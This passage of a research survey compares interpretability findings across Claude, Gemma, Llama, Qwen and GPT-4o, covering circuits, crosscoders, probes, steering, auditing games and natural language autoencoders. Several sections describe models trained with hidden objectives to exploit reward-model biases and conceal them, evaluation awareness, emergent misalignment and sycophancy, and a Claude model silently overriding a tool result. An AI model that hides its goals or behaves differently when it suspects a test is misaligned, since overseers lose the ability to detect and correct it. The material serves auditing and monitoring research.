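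The researchers also found a way that familiarity affects recall. Certain attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, retrieve facts about a name from the position where it appears. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made these heads attend less to the name, so less information reached the end of the question.

A few months later, Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku described a circuit with a similar role. In this circuit, a familiar name activates a group of "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features on a question about Michael Batkin, an invented person, Haiku replied that he played chess instead of declining to answer.

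The same circuit may explain some ordinary hallucinations. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a well-known paper that he didn't write. The name was familiar enough to suppress "can't answer", although Haiku didn't have the fact it needed.

Both studies found that the model represents whether it knows a name, and that changing this representation can turn an answer into a refusal or the reverse. Some of their apparent disagreement comes from using methods that detect different things. Anthropic's attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they would not show the effect on attention heads that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma. The Gemma study did not trace the features that lead from an unknown name to a refusal, so it can't show whether Gemma refuses by default.

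Both mechanisms could exist in both models. An outsider could check half of this today, since circuit-tracer has transcoders for the chat versions of Gemma 3. They would test whether features for refusing are active on any question and weaken when the name is familiar. Only Anthropic's staff could look for the attention effect in Claude.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers want to know what changes inside a base model when they turn it into an assistant. Training a separate dictionary for each version doesn't help much, because there is no simple way to match their features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a single dictionary on both versions, and reports trying this on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

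In this kind of crosscoder, each feature has one strength f on a given token but two directions, one for each model. The loss adds the reconstruction errors of both models and a sparsity penalty:

loss = ‖x_base − x̂_base‖² + ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² + λ × sum over features of fᵢ(‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖)

If a feature's directions in the base and chat models are about equally long, both models use it. If the base direction is close to zero length, the feature seems to be new in the chat model. Developers most want to examine these new features.

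In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many of the features that looked new in the chat model were also present in the base model. They traced this error to the crosscoder's sparsity penalty, which can cause it in two ways.

One is shrinkage, which also affected the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. Suppose a concept has a strength of 6 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. As in the earlier example, the penalty lowers each strength by λ/2, but not below zero. With λ = 1, the crosscoder records 5.5 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept then looks new in the chat model, although fine-tuning only made it stronger.

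The penalty can also let the crosscoder split a shared concept in two. Suppose both models represent a concept with a direction of length 1, and the concept is active with strength 4. One shared feature adds a penalty of λ × 4 × (1 + 1) = 8λ. Two separate features, one for each model, add 4λ + 4λ = 8λ. Because the totals are equal, the penalty doesn't discourage the crosscoder from learning a "base only" and a "chat only" feature that are active on the same tokens.

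To find such cases, Minder and colleagues took each feature that seemed specific to the chat model and measured how much its direction helped explain the base model's activations. They then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of active features on average across a batch of tokens. BatchTopK doesn't shrink feature strengths, and a concept split between the models takes up two of those active features instead of one. The features that remained specific to the chat model were easier to interpret and included ones for refusing, false information and personal questions to the model.

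Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had meanwhile reported in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model in their own crosscoders tended to be active on many tokens and to mix several meanings. They required the two models to share a group of features and gave that group a weaker sparsity penalty. The shared group could then capture the common, frequently active content, and the remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret.

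This update wasn't a response to the Gemma paper, which came out about two months later. The complaints were also different, since Anthropic's researchers found exclusive features hard to interpret, while Minder and colleagues found that many features classed as exclusive weren't. But each group got better features from the same pair of models after changing the training objective, which is good evidence that the fault was in the crosscoder. A list of "new" features found with the original objective shouldn't be used as evidence about Claude or Gemma without a check like the one Minder and colleagues ran.

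OpenAI has compared models with ordinary SAEs instead. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes how the company studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers picked the features whose activations differed most between the original and fine-tuned models, then steered with those features to see which caused the bad behaviour.

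Using one dictionary for both versions avoids the two problems with the crosscoder penalty, but a dictionary trained before the fine-tuning has no feature for anything the fine-tuning adds. Also, a large change in activation doesn't mean a feature causes the behaviour, so the steering step is essential.

### Detecting harmful requests

Developers also want to use a model's activations to notice when a user asks for something dangerous. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which calculates

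score = w · x + b

from an activation vector x and raises an alarm if the score is high enough. Training sets w and b from labelled examples of harmful and harmless prompts. A rival approach first converts x into dictionary features and trains the classifier on those. People can then read which features it relies on.

Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained classifiers to recognise prompts about biological weapons from the activations of a Claude model. They reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that classifiers based on dictionary learning features did about as well as those based on raw activations, and in some tests better.

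Google DeepMind's interpretability team got a different result on Gemma 2 9B. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in prompts, including kinds of prompts that were missing from the training data. Some of these were jailbreaks, which are written to get around a model's safety training. Linear probes were nearly perfect even on these unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature fitted the training examples well enough. A classifier with about 20 features fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but it was clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar ones.

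Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one trained on the activations themselves, so the SAE had lost information useful for classification.

The two reports are poor evidence that dictionaries work better on Claude than on Gemma, because the studies also differed in their dictionaries, their prompts and how they combined information from many tokens.

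A prompt has many tokens, so a classifier has to reduce their activations to one score, and how it does this can decide whether features or raw activations perform better. Taking a feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt makes sense because it shows whether the concept came up at all. The highest value of one coordinate of the raw activations means very little, so a comparison that uses the maximum for both favours the features.

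In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features improve classifiers on open models, using 113 datasets. Features seemed to help when a classifier used many tokens, but a better baseline without an SAE achieved similar results. The researchers also tested conditions where features might be expected to help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes or mislabelled data. Features sometimes did better on individual datasets but gave no consistent advantage.

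This is to be expected, because a dictionary can't add information that the activations lack. It can only make the useful information easier to find, and a linear probe with enough labelled examples finds that information without a dictionary. Showing a real difference between Claude and Gemma would require testing both with the same prompts, the same strong baseline, and dictionaries of similar quality.

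Researchers may not need a dictionary even when they have no labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested individual neurons in open-weight models as detectors of harmful text. They chose the neurons by which texts activated them and by what they added to the output. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The work came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Anthropic could repeat it on Claude without training anything.

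### Probes for Gemini and Claude

Google has since prepared linear probes and related designs for its proprietary model, Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The main new difficulty was that probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones, and Gemini users may paste in whole documents or code repositories.

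A probe that averages its scores over all tokens can miss a suspicious request in a long prompt. Suppose 20 tokens in a prompt are suspicious and score 1 each, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.1 in a prompt of 200 tokens and 0.001 in one of 20,000. A threshold set for the short prompt will miss the long one, although both contain the same request. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed probes that respond to the highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them.

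This solved much of the length problem but not all the others. The researchers also tested multi-turn conversations, known jailbreaks, and attackers who adapted their prompts to the probe. Doing well on all of these required varied training data as well as a better probe.

A probe takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model has already computed the activations. Having a second language model read the whole conversation takes more. Kramár and colleagues got the best balance of accuracy and compute by combining the two, using the second model only when the probe's result was uncertain. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

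Anthropic has also moved to probes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined linear probes on Claude's activations with separate classifier models to block jailbreaks using much less compute. Two companies that had reported opposite results for SAE features thus both chose probes for production, which makes it less likely that differences between their models caused the earlier disagreement.

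Dictionaries still have one advantage over probes, which is that someone reading the active features may notice a problem nobody had thought to label. To train a probe, developers have to know what they are looking for and collect examples of it.

### A correction to the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which turns activations into words the model is disposed to say, is a more recent example of an Anthropic method that was improved elsewhere and then brought back to the company. A post on the forum LessWrong proposed the R-lens, a version that is more faithful in early layers.

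Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, built this improvement into a new version, the J++ lens, which uses the R-lens's way of tracing effects backwards through the model instead of the original lens's. The original lens also averages the effect of small changes over many token positions with equal weight, though some positions contribute mostly noise. For the J++ lens, the researchers sort the activations at each layer into clusters, fit a separate matrix to each cluster, and learn how much weight to give each matrix. In practice, the weights mainly discard the bad clusters.

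In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the new lens showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier version. It is still a single matrix per layer, so anyone who uses the original lens can switch to it. They released code and fitted lenses, and the public demonstration runs on Qwen 3.6 27B. Nanda's partial replication on that model used the original lens, so it would be worth repeating with the new one.

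### Persona vectors and simple steering

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, found directions for character traits in two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, was one of the researchers. They studied three traits in most detail: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to make up facts. For each trait, a language model writes instructions that encourage it, instructions that discourage it, and questions that could bring it out. The persona vector is then a simple difference:

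v = average activation in responses that show the trait − average activation in responses that don't

Adding v to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. The researchers also measured how far a set of training data would push a model along v, which let them flag harmful data before training on it. In another experiment, they added v during fine-tuning so that training would shift the model itself less in that direction, and the model showed less of the trait after they removed v.

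Chen and colleagues did not report these experiments on Claude. The closest published work on Claude, Anthropic's *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), uses the same kind of average. Researchers found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 by averaging activations over stories about characters who feel each emotion, and steering with these directions changed the model's behaviour. This supports the general method, but it doesn't show that a sycophancy vector would flag bad training data for Claude as it did for Qwen.

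Anthropic also used simple steering on Sonnet 4.5 to reduce evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Otherwise, a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test would pass. Nanda (2025) uses this work as a central example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, because simple steering had proved more effective than complex methods. The team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also begins its argument with this example. This result on a proprietary model changed what researchers at a competing company chose to work on, even though they couldn't rerun the experiment.

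Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. It used to focus on fully decomposing models into interpretable parts, but now puts more weight on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). This is partly because models increasingly reason without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore wants better ways of monitoring activations directly.

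These priorities favour methods that take little compute to move between models. A probe or a persona vector needs only some example texts and a few passes through the model, so a developer can make a new one for every release. A cross-layer transcoder has to be trained again, which takes a great deal of compute.

### How much stays unpublished

Nobody outside the companies knows what share of this work they publish, but it is probably small. Anthropic says its Circuits Updates include some points it is "unlikely to ever write a paper about". In the January 2024 update, it reported training dictionaries on models with billions of parameters and finding features for the same concept in many languages, but it didn't name the models or say how many features it had checked. Anthropic published a fuller account four months later in the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, but most of the notes in the updates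 never became papers.

The work companies publish probably leans towards successes, because a company gains little by announcing that an outside method failed on its own model. Google DeepMind's negative results for SAEs are a valuable exception, but they were on Gemma, where a detailed report reveals nothing about Gemini. The lack of a published result for a method on Claude or Gemini is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried it.

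## Repeating feature steering and model audits on open models

For 24 hours in May 2024, anyone could chat with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment on Claude itself because they had neither the model nor the dictionary of features that Anthropic had used to change it. In 2025, David Louapre of Hugging Face repeated it by finding a similar feature in an open model. Other researchers have used open models to repeat OpenAI's search for features behind broad misbehaviour in GPT-4o and Anthropic's test of whether investigators can discover a model's hidden objective.

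### Golden Gate Claude and two ways to steer

Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by turning up only the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature, without retraining the model or adding a hidden prompt to talk about the bridge. When users asked how to spend $10, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car eager to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

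There are two common ways to turn a feature up. The simpler one adds the feature's direction to the activation vector at every token:

x′ = x + αd

Here d is scaled to length 1, and α is the strength the researcher chooses.

The other way is clamping, which fixes the feature's strength at α, whatever it was before. The researcher encodes x with the dictionary, replaces the feature's strength f with α, and decodes the result. The researcher then adds back the part of x that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. Everything cancels except the change to the one feature:

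x′ = x + (α − f)d

On tokens where the feature is inactive, f is zero and the two methods do the same thing. They differ where the feature is already active. Suppose α is 8.5 and the model has just written "Eiffel", where an Eiffel Tower feature has a strength of 4.77. Adding raises the feature's strength to 13.27, while clamping sets it to 8.5. A steered model often writes about its topic, so adding will often overshoot.

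In the Claude 3 Sonnet study, Anthropic used clamping and expressed α as a multiple of the highest activation seen in the dictionary's training text. It set the bridge feature to 10 times that maximum and a transit infrastructure feature to 5 times. Values within the normal range seldom had interesting effects, while values around 100 times the maximum usually produced nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

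### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and knew of no earlier public reproduction. Published dictionaries covered seven of the model's 32 layers. In layer 15, Louapre found one feature that was clearly about the Eiffel Tower, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77.

Five to ten times that maximum is a strength of about 24 to 48, but in Louapre's first trials, almost any strength above 20 turned Llama's output into gibberish.

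To find a better value, Louapre needed a way to score the answers. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 everyday instructions, with one half for choosing the settings and the other for the final test. A second language model, GPT-OSS, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for mentioning the Eiffel Tower, for following the instruction, and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

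score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, but one with 2, 2 and 0 scores 0. A model therefore can't score well by repeating "Eiffel" endlessly or by giving a good answer that never mentions the tower.

Louapre then tried a range of strengths, using simple addition, on 50 of the instructions. A typical activation vector in layer 15 has a length of about 15, which gives a second way to express the strengths:

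| Strength | Multiple of the feature's maximum | Relative to the vector's length | Effect on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 5 | about 1 or less | less than a third | almost none |
| 8.5 | 1.8 | just over half | best overall score |
| above 10 | more than 2 | more than two-thirds | fluency collapses |
| 24 to 48 | 5 to 10 (Anthropic's range) | 1.6 to 3.2 times | gibberish |

Even the best strength did not suit every prompt. For "Who are you?", a strength of 8 made Llama describe itself as a large metal structure, and 11 produced gibberish. For a request for business ideas, 8 had no obvious effect and 11 worked well.

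In the final test on 400 instructions, the steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. Its average overall score was 0.44. Any answer without a zero scores at least 1 overall, so at least 56% of the answers must have scored zero on at least one of the three measures. An unsteered Llama with a system prompt to mention the Eiffel Tower every time scored 1.67.

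Clamping at the same strength increased mentions of the Eiffel Tower without harming the other scores. Making sampling less random and slightly penalizing repeated words then improved fluency. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers at once helped only slightly more, perhaps because the features largely duplicated each other.

Louapre could not explain why Claude tolerated such high multiples. A feature's maximum activation may be a poor unit for comparing models. In Llama, this maximum is about a third of the vector's length, so ten times the maximum is about three times that length. If the bridge feature's maximum were only a twentieth of the length of Claude's vectors, ten times the maximum would be half their length, close to the best setting for Llama. Shrinkage in Anthropic's dictionary would also have lowered the recorded maximum. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this.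 Someone moving a steering experiment to a new model should therefore start at around half the typical vector length and test several strengths from there.

### AxBench and the quality of the labels

Golden Gate Claude was one striking example, and it did not show how well steering works for an ordinary feature. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested this on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using two layers of each. For each layer they took 500 concepts from the automatic labels that Neuronpedia gives to Gemma Scope features. Louapre borrowed the three scores and the harmonic mean from this benchmark. These are the average results for some of the methods, out of a maximum of 2:

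| Method | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added parameters) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both detection and steering) | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |

The fourth method uses the same kind of average as persona vectors, and it beat the SAE features here. Anthropic's researchers had found the opposite in the Claude 3 Sonnet study. Of the seven concepts they tested, the two methods were about equally effective for two, and only the features steered usefully for the other five. But they had picked concepts for which feature steering was already known to work, and they built each of the other method's directions from a handful of examples, while Wu and colleagues used 144 per concept. The two results are therefore compatible, and neither is good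 evidence of a difference between Claude and Gemma.

Louapre's steering scores were higher than those in AxBench. Louapre partly reconciles the results by concluding that SAE steering can work with a well-chosen feature, clamping and suitable sampling settings, but still falls well short of a direct instruction. Louapre adds that the scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different models, concepts and dictionaries. It remains unexplained why clamping beat adding on Llama, when Wu and colleagues had found clamping less effective on Gemma.

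Choosing the feature carefully probably matters a lot. Louapre read the texts that activated each candidate and kept only those clearly about the Eiffel Tower. AxBench relied on automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract meanings. Steering with a mislabeled feature will score badly even if the feature has a strong and consistent effect on the output.

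Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this explanation on Gemma 2 9B. They labelled features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts by topic. A feature active mainly on posts tagged "baseball" got that label. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA result, but below prompting.

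This supports the view that bad labels explain much of the poor result in AxBench. It doesn't show that most features steer well, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each site. They also point out that prompting has an advantage, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. A prompt is the better tool for getting a chatbot to talk about baseball. Steering is more useful for checking a feature's label, because it tests whether the feature affects the output as the label predicts.

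### Persona features in GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama

OpenAI used steering to search for the causes of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, in GPT-4o. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the researchers trained a dictionary on the base model's activations, tested which features could make the original, well-behaved model misbehave, and found that feature 10 was the most effective.

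In the pretraining text, this feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In real chats, it was most active on jailbreaks that tried to give the assistant a different personality. OpenAI called it the "toxic persona" feature. Since the dictionary came from the base model, GPT-4o must have represented this kind of character before the harmful fine-tuning, which probably just made it more active.

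Arditi and Chen (2025) repeated the search on Qwen and Llama in *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* and found the same kind of feature. Louapre's Eiffel Tower feature came from one of the dictionaries published with that work. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows the original study and Arditi and Chen in looking for features related to jailbreaks, uncensored characters, toxic content, manipulation or mockery. It also looks for features that become less active after the harmful fine-tuning, such as those for refusals, safety advice and empathy.

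Similar labels are only moderate evidence of a shared mechanism. Large dictionaries have so many features that researchers looking for toxic characters are likely to find some. A better comparison selects features by their activations before considering their labels. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* does this by ranking features by how much their activity changed, using a comparison that cancels out changes due only to the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each subject, it keeps the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases. Running the same procedure and then the same steering test on GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama could show whether the features also have the same function.

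### The auditing game on Claude and Llama

Steering tests a feature that someone has already found, whereas an auditor knows only that a model may have something wrong with it. To study this situation, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a model organism, a model with a deliberate flaw, from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Four teams then tried to find its hidden objective.

The objective was to exploit errors in reward models, which score answers during post-training. The researchers wrote documents about an invented University of Oxford study that had found 52 biases in all reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They trained the Claude model on these documents, then trained it to act on most of the biases. A team had to find the single motive behind the odd habits, not just the habits themselves.

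Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. They reused the invented documents but changed the next stage of training. Marks and colleagues had used example answers followed by reinforcement learning, which needs infrastructure that few outside groups have. The Llama version instead used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. Here, the preferred answer was the one that exploited more biases.

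Sheshadri and colleagues left five biases out of this stage to check that Llama had learned the general objective and not just a list of habits. The model exploited those too, although it had only read about them. When they trained on example answers without the comparisons, the model generalised less well.

They then tried two sampling techniques from the original audit. In one, the model writes the next message from the user's point of view. In the other, it completes a third-person description of an assistant that behaves strangely. Both can reveal information that the model would not give when speaking as the assistant. On Claude, the first technique revealed the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. On Llama, both rates were close to zero.

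The first difference could easily be chance. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times, and if Llama's true rate were also 1.2%, they would have a 30% chance of seeing no cases (0.988¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30). The second difference is too large to attribute to chance. If the true rate were 11.4%, the probability of seeing at most one case in 100 runs would be less than one in 10,000.

Claude and Llama also went through different versions of a final training stage that discouraged them from revealing the objective, and both techniques had worked on Llama before that stage. The difference in training is therefore a more likely explanation for the results than Claude being easier to audit.

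The researchers also examined Llama's internal features with Goodfire's existing dictionary, which they did not retrain on the invented documents. They summed each feature's activation at the token that introduces the assistant's reply over all the DPO prompts, then examined the top 20 features. One of them, feature 30277, was active when the model put a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or told the user to vote. These habits have little in common except that they exploit a supposed bias. The feature was also active on the invented documents that described these habits.

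This is evidence that Llama represents the habits as related, but much weaker evidence that an auditor would have found the objective. In the original Llama, the feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical text, and somewhat on text about machine learning. An auditor who saw only those examples would probably have overlooked it. Sheshadri and colleagues knew what they were looking for, and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

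### Why a useful tool may not help an auditor

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this difference between evidence that exists and evidence an auditor can use in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to 10 guesses at the end of each run, and it succeeded if any was right.

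With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in about 37% of runs. The best tools had success rates above 50% and did not examine the audited model's internals. They used a second language model to write many varied prompts for techniques such as sampling the user's side of a conversation. For example, one audited model gave excessive praise only to Anthropic researchers. When the tool had it write messages as a user, some of them began by mentioning a job at Anthropic. The agent used these messages in new conversations and saw the excessive praise.

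A related technique had almost never worked on the Llama version of the auditing game, which also started from Llama 3.3 70B. So that failure must have depended on how the researchers trained the model or used the technique, rather than on a general property of Llama.

Tools that read the model's activations had mixed results. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation vector, worked best. In one group of models, they raised the success rate for finding opposition to AI regulation from 0% to 88%. SAEs helped less often. In one successful case, the features most active on 50 unrelated prompts included several about AI governance and regulation, which gave the agent a topic to ask about.

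Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without an agent and had a language model judge whether its output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test hardly improved the agent's results, for three reasons:

- The agent often used a good tool only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary conversation.
- It followed false leads, because some tools suggested problems that weren't there, and lists of SAE features were mostly irrelevant.
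- It sometimes saw the right behaviour but didn't recognise it as the hidden one.

Feature 30277 would pass the first kind of test because it responds to the hidden objective, but it would pass the second only if someone noticed it among tens of thousands of others and guessed what it means. Reports that a method "works" on Claude or Llama are hard to compare without knowing which test was used. The AuditBench agent was an AI system, so a better agent could close some of the gap without any change to the tools.

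### Natural language autoencoders

Expressing evidence in words can make it easier to use. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained language models to describe activations in ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it represents an activation as a short text instead of a list of feature strengths.

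It has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation vector h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation z. The reconstructor reads only this explanation and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the error

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. An explanation that leaves out important information makes the vector harder to rebuild. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that allow a better reconstruction.

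The verbalizer has never received an activation vector in this form, and without preparation it writes nonsense. Both parts of the NLA therefore first learn from summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 describes what a model might represent at a given point in a text. The NLA explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations after this preparation and 60–80% after full training.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

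An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were a Russian speaker writing in English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

In another case, a calculation tool was set up to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The explanations suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

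The researchers also steered Claude by editing explanations. They passed the original and edited text through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to Claude's activations. In one experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made odd answers much more common, although the edit didn't mention which number to choose. This is good evidence that the explanation had captured something Claude was using. A similar edit to a planned rhyme worked only about half the time.

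Anthropic has used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Claude does not put into words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA explanations showed signs of it in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and in under 1% of ordinary Claude conversations. The rates tended to fall when researchers made the test prompts more realistic, as one would expect if the measure works. Because the researchers counted a transcript if even one of 50 sampled tokens showed a sign, the rates are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude recognises one.

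The main weakness is that explanations can be false. For a text about Korean history, an explanation might name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is more reliable than the details, and a claim that appears at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about Claude's reasoning this way, so the researchers look for support from other methods.

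Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to an AI agent investigating the original Claude model from the auditing game, which had a hidden objective. Without access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of runs with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. Earlier successes at this task had depended on tracing the behaviour back to the training data.

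The agent could also use an SAE trained on the same general text as the NLA. With it, the agent found features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for reward-model bias. On Llama, by contrast, an unmodified SAE had one feature connecting many of the habits. But the tests differed, because the agent had to recognise the motive for itself, while the researchers who examined Llama already knew it. The NLA also had an advantage over the SAE, because it started as a copy of the flawed model and so had already learned about the invented study.

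Anthropic released its training code and NLAs for several open models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes the two that anyone can use on Neuronpedia, for the chat versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. They read layers 41 and 53. The verbalizer on the download page *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av* is for the chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B and reads layer 20, as its name indicates.

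Training a natural language autoencoder takes a lot of computation. The reinforcement learning stage for Gemma took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, or about 576 processor-hours. Outside groups can train autoencoders for smaller models. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports training one for Qwen 2.5 7B with Anthropic's code and a fifth of the usual documents. The autoencoder explained 70% of the variance, within the range Anthropic reports for Claude. That shows the method works on an open model, but a good reconstruction score does not guarantee that the explanations are true.

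Early evidence also suggests that these tools can work across models. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* describes fitting a linear map from Qwen's activations to Gemma's and using it to translate 45 Qwen features. Gemma's verbalizer had never received Qwen activations, but its explanations of the translated features were much closer to those of Qwen's verbalizer than explanations of random directions were.

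The open versions were trained differently from the Claude ones. Half the activations used in their reinforcement learning came from chats, compared with about 5% for the Claude versions, so the open versions may describe conversations better.

An obvious next experiment is to try the released Llama NLA on the Llama version of the auditing game, since both come from the same chat model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they did not study this carefully. The choice of layer could be a problem. On Claude, an NLA just before the middle of the model produced explanations that mentioned reward-model bias, while a later NLA, two-thirds of the way through, mentioned only individual habits. The released Llama NLA uses layer 53 of 80, which is also about two-thirds of the way through. If it misses the objective, the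 next step would be to train one for an earlier layer.

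## Repeating circuit findings on open models: planning, arithmetic and line length

The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin was one of the simpler circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Gemma 2 2B has a similar one. Anthropic's researchers also found that Haiku chooses a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, counts the characters in a line of text, adds numbers along two parallel paths, and uses many of the same features in different languages. Other groups have looked for these mechanisms in open models, but seldom with Anthropic's exact methods, so differences in their results may come from the tools.

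### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph suggested that Haiku planned the rhyme in advance, rather than improvising most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline token after the first line. The "rabbit" features also activated features for comparisons, which are active before phrases such as "like a".

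When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the words before the rhyme changed too. They also activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and the line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Haiku normally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" activated it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

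### Defining planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen divide this result into forward and backward planning. A model plans forward if its internal representation of a word causes it to produce that word at some point after the next token. It plans backward if the same representation also causes it to write a context in which the word fits. They call it planning only when a model does both.

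For example, when a model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", it may already represent Austin at the word "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin", this is forward planning. There is probably no backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

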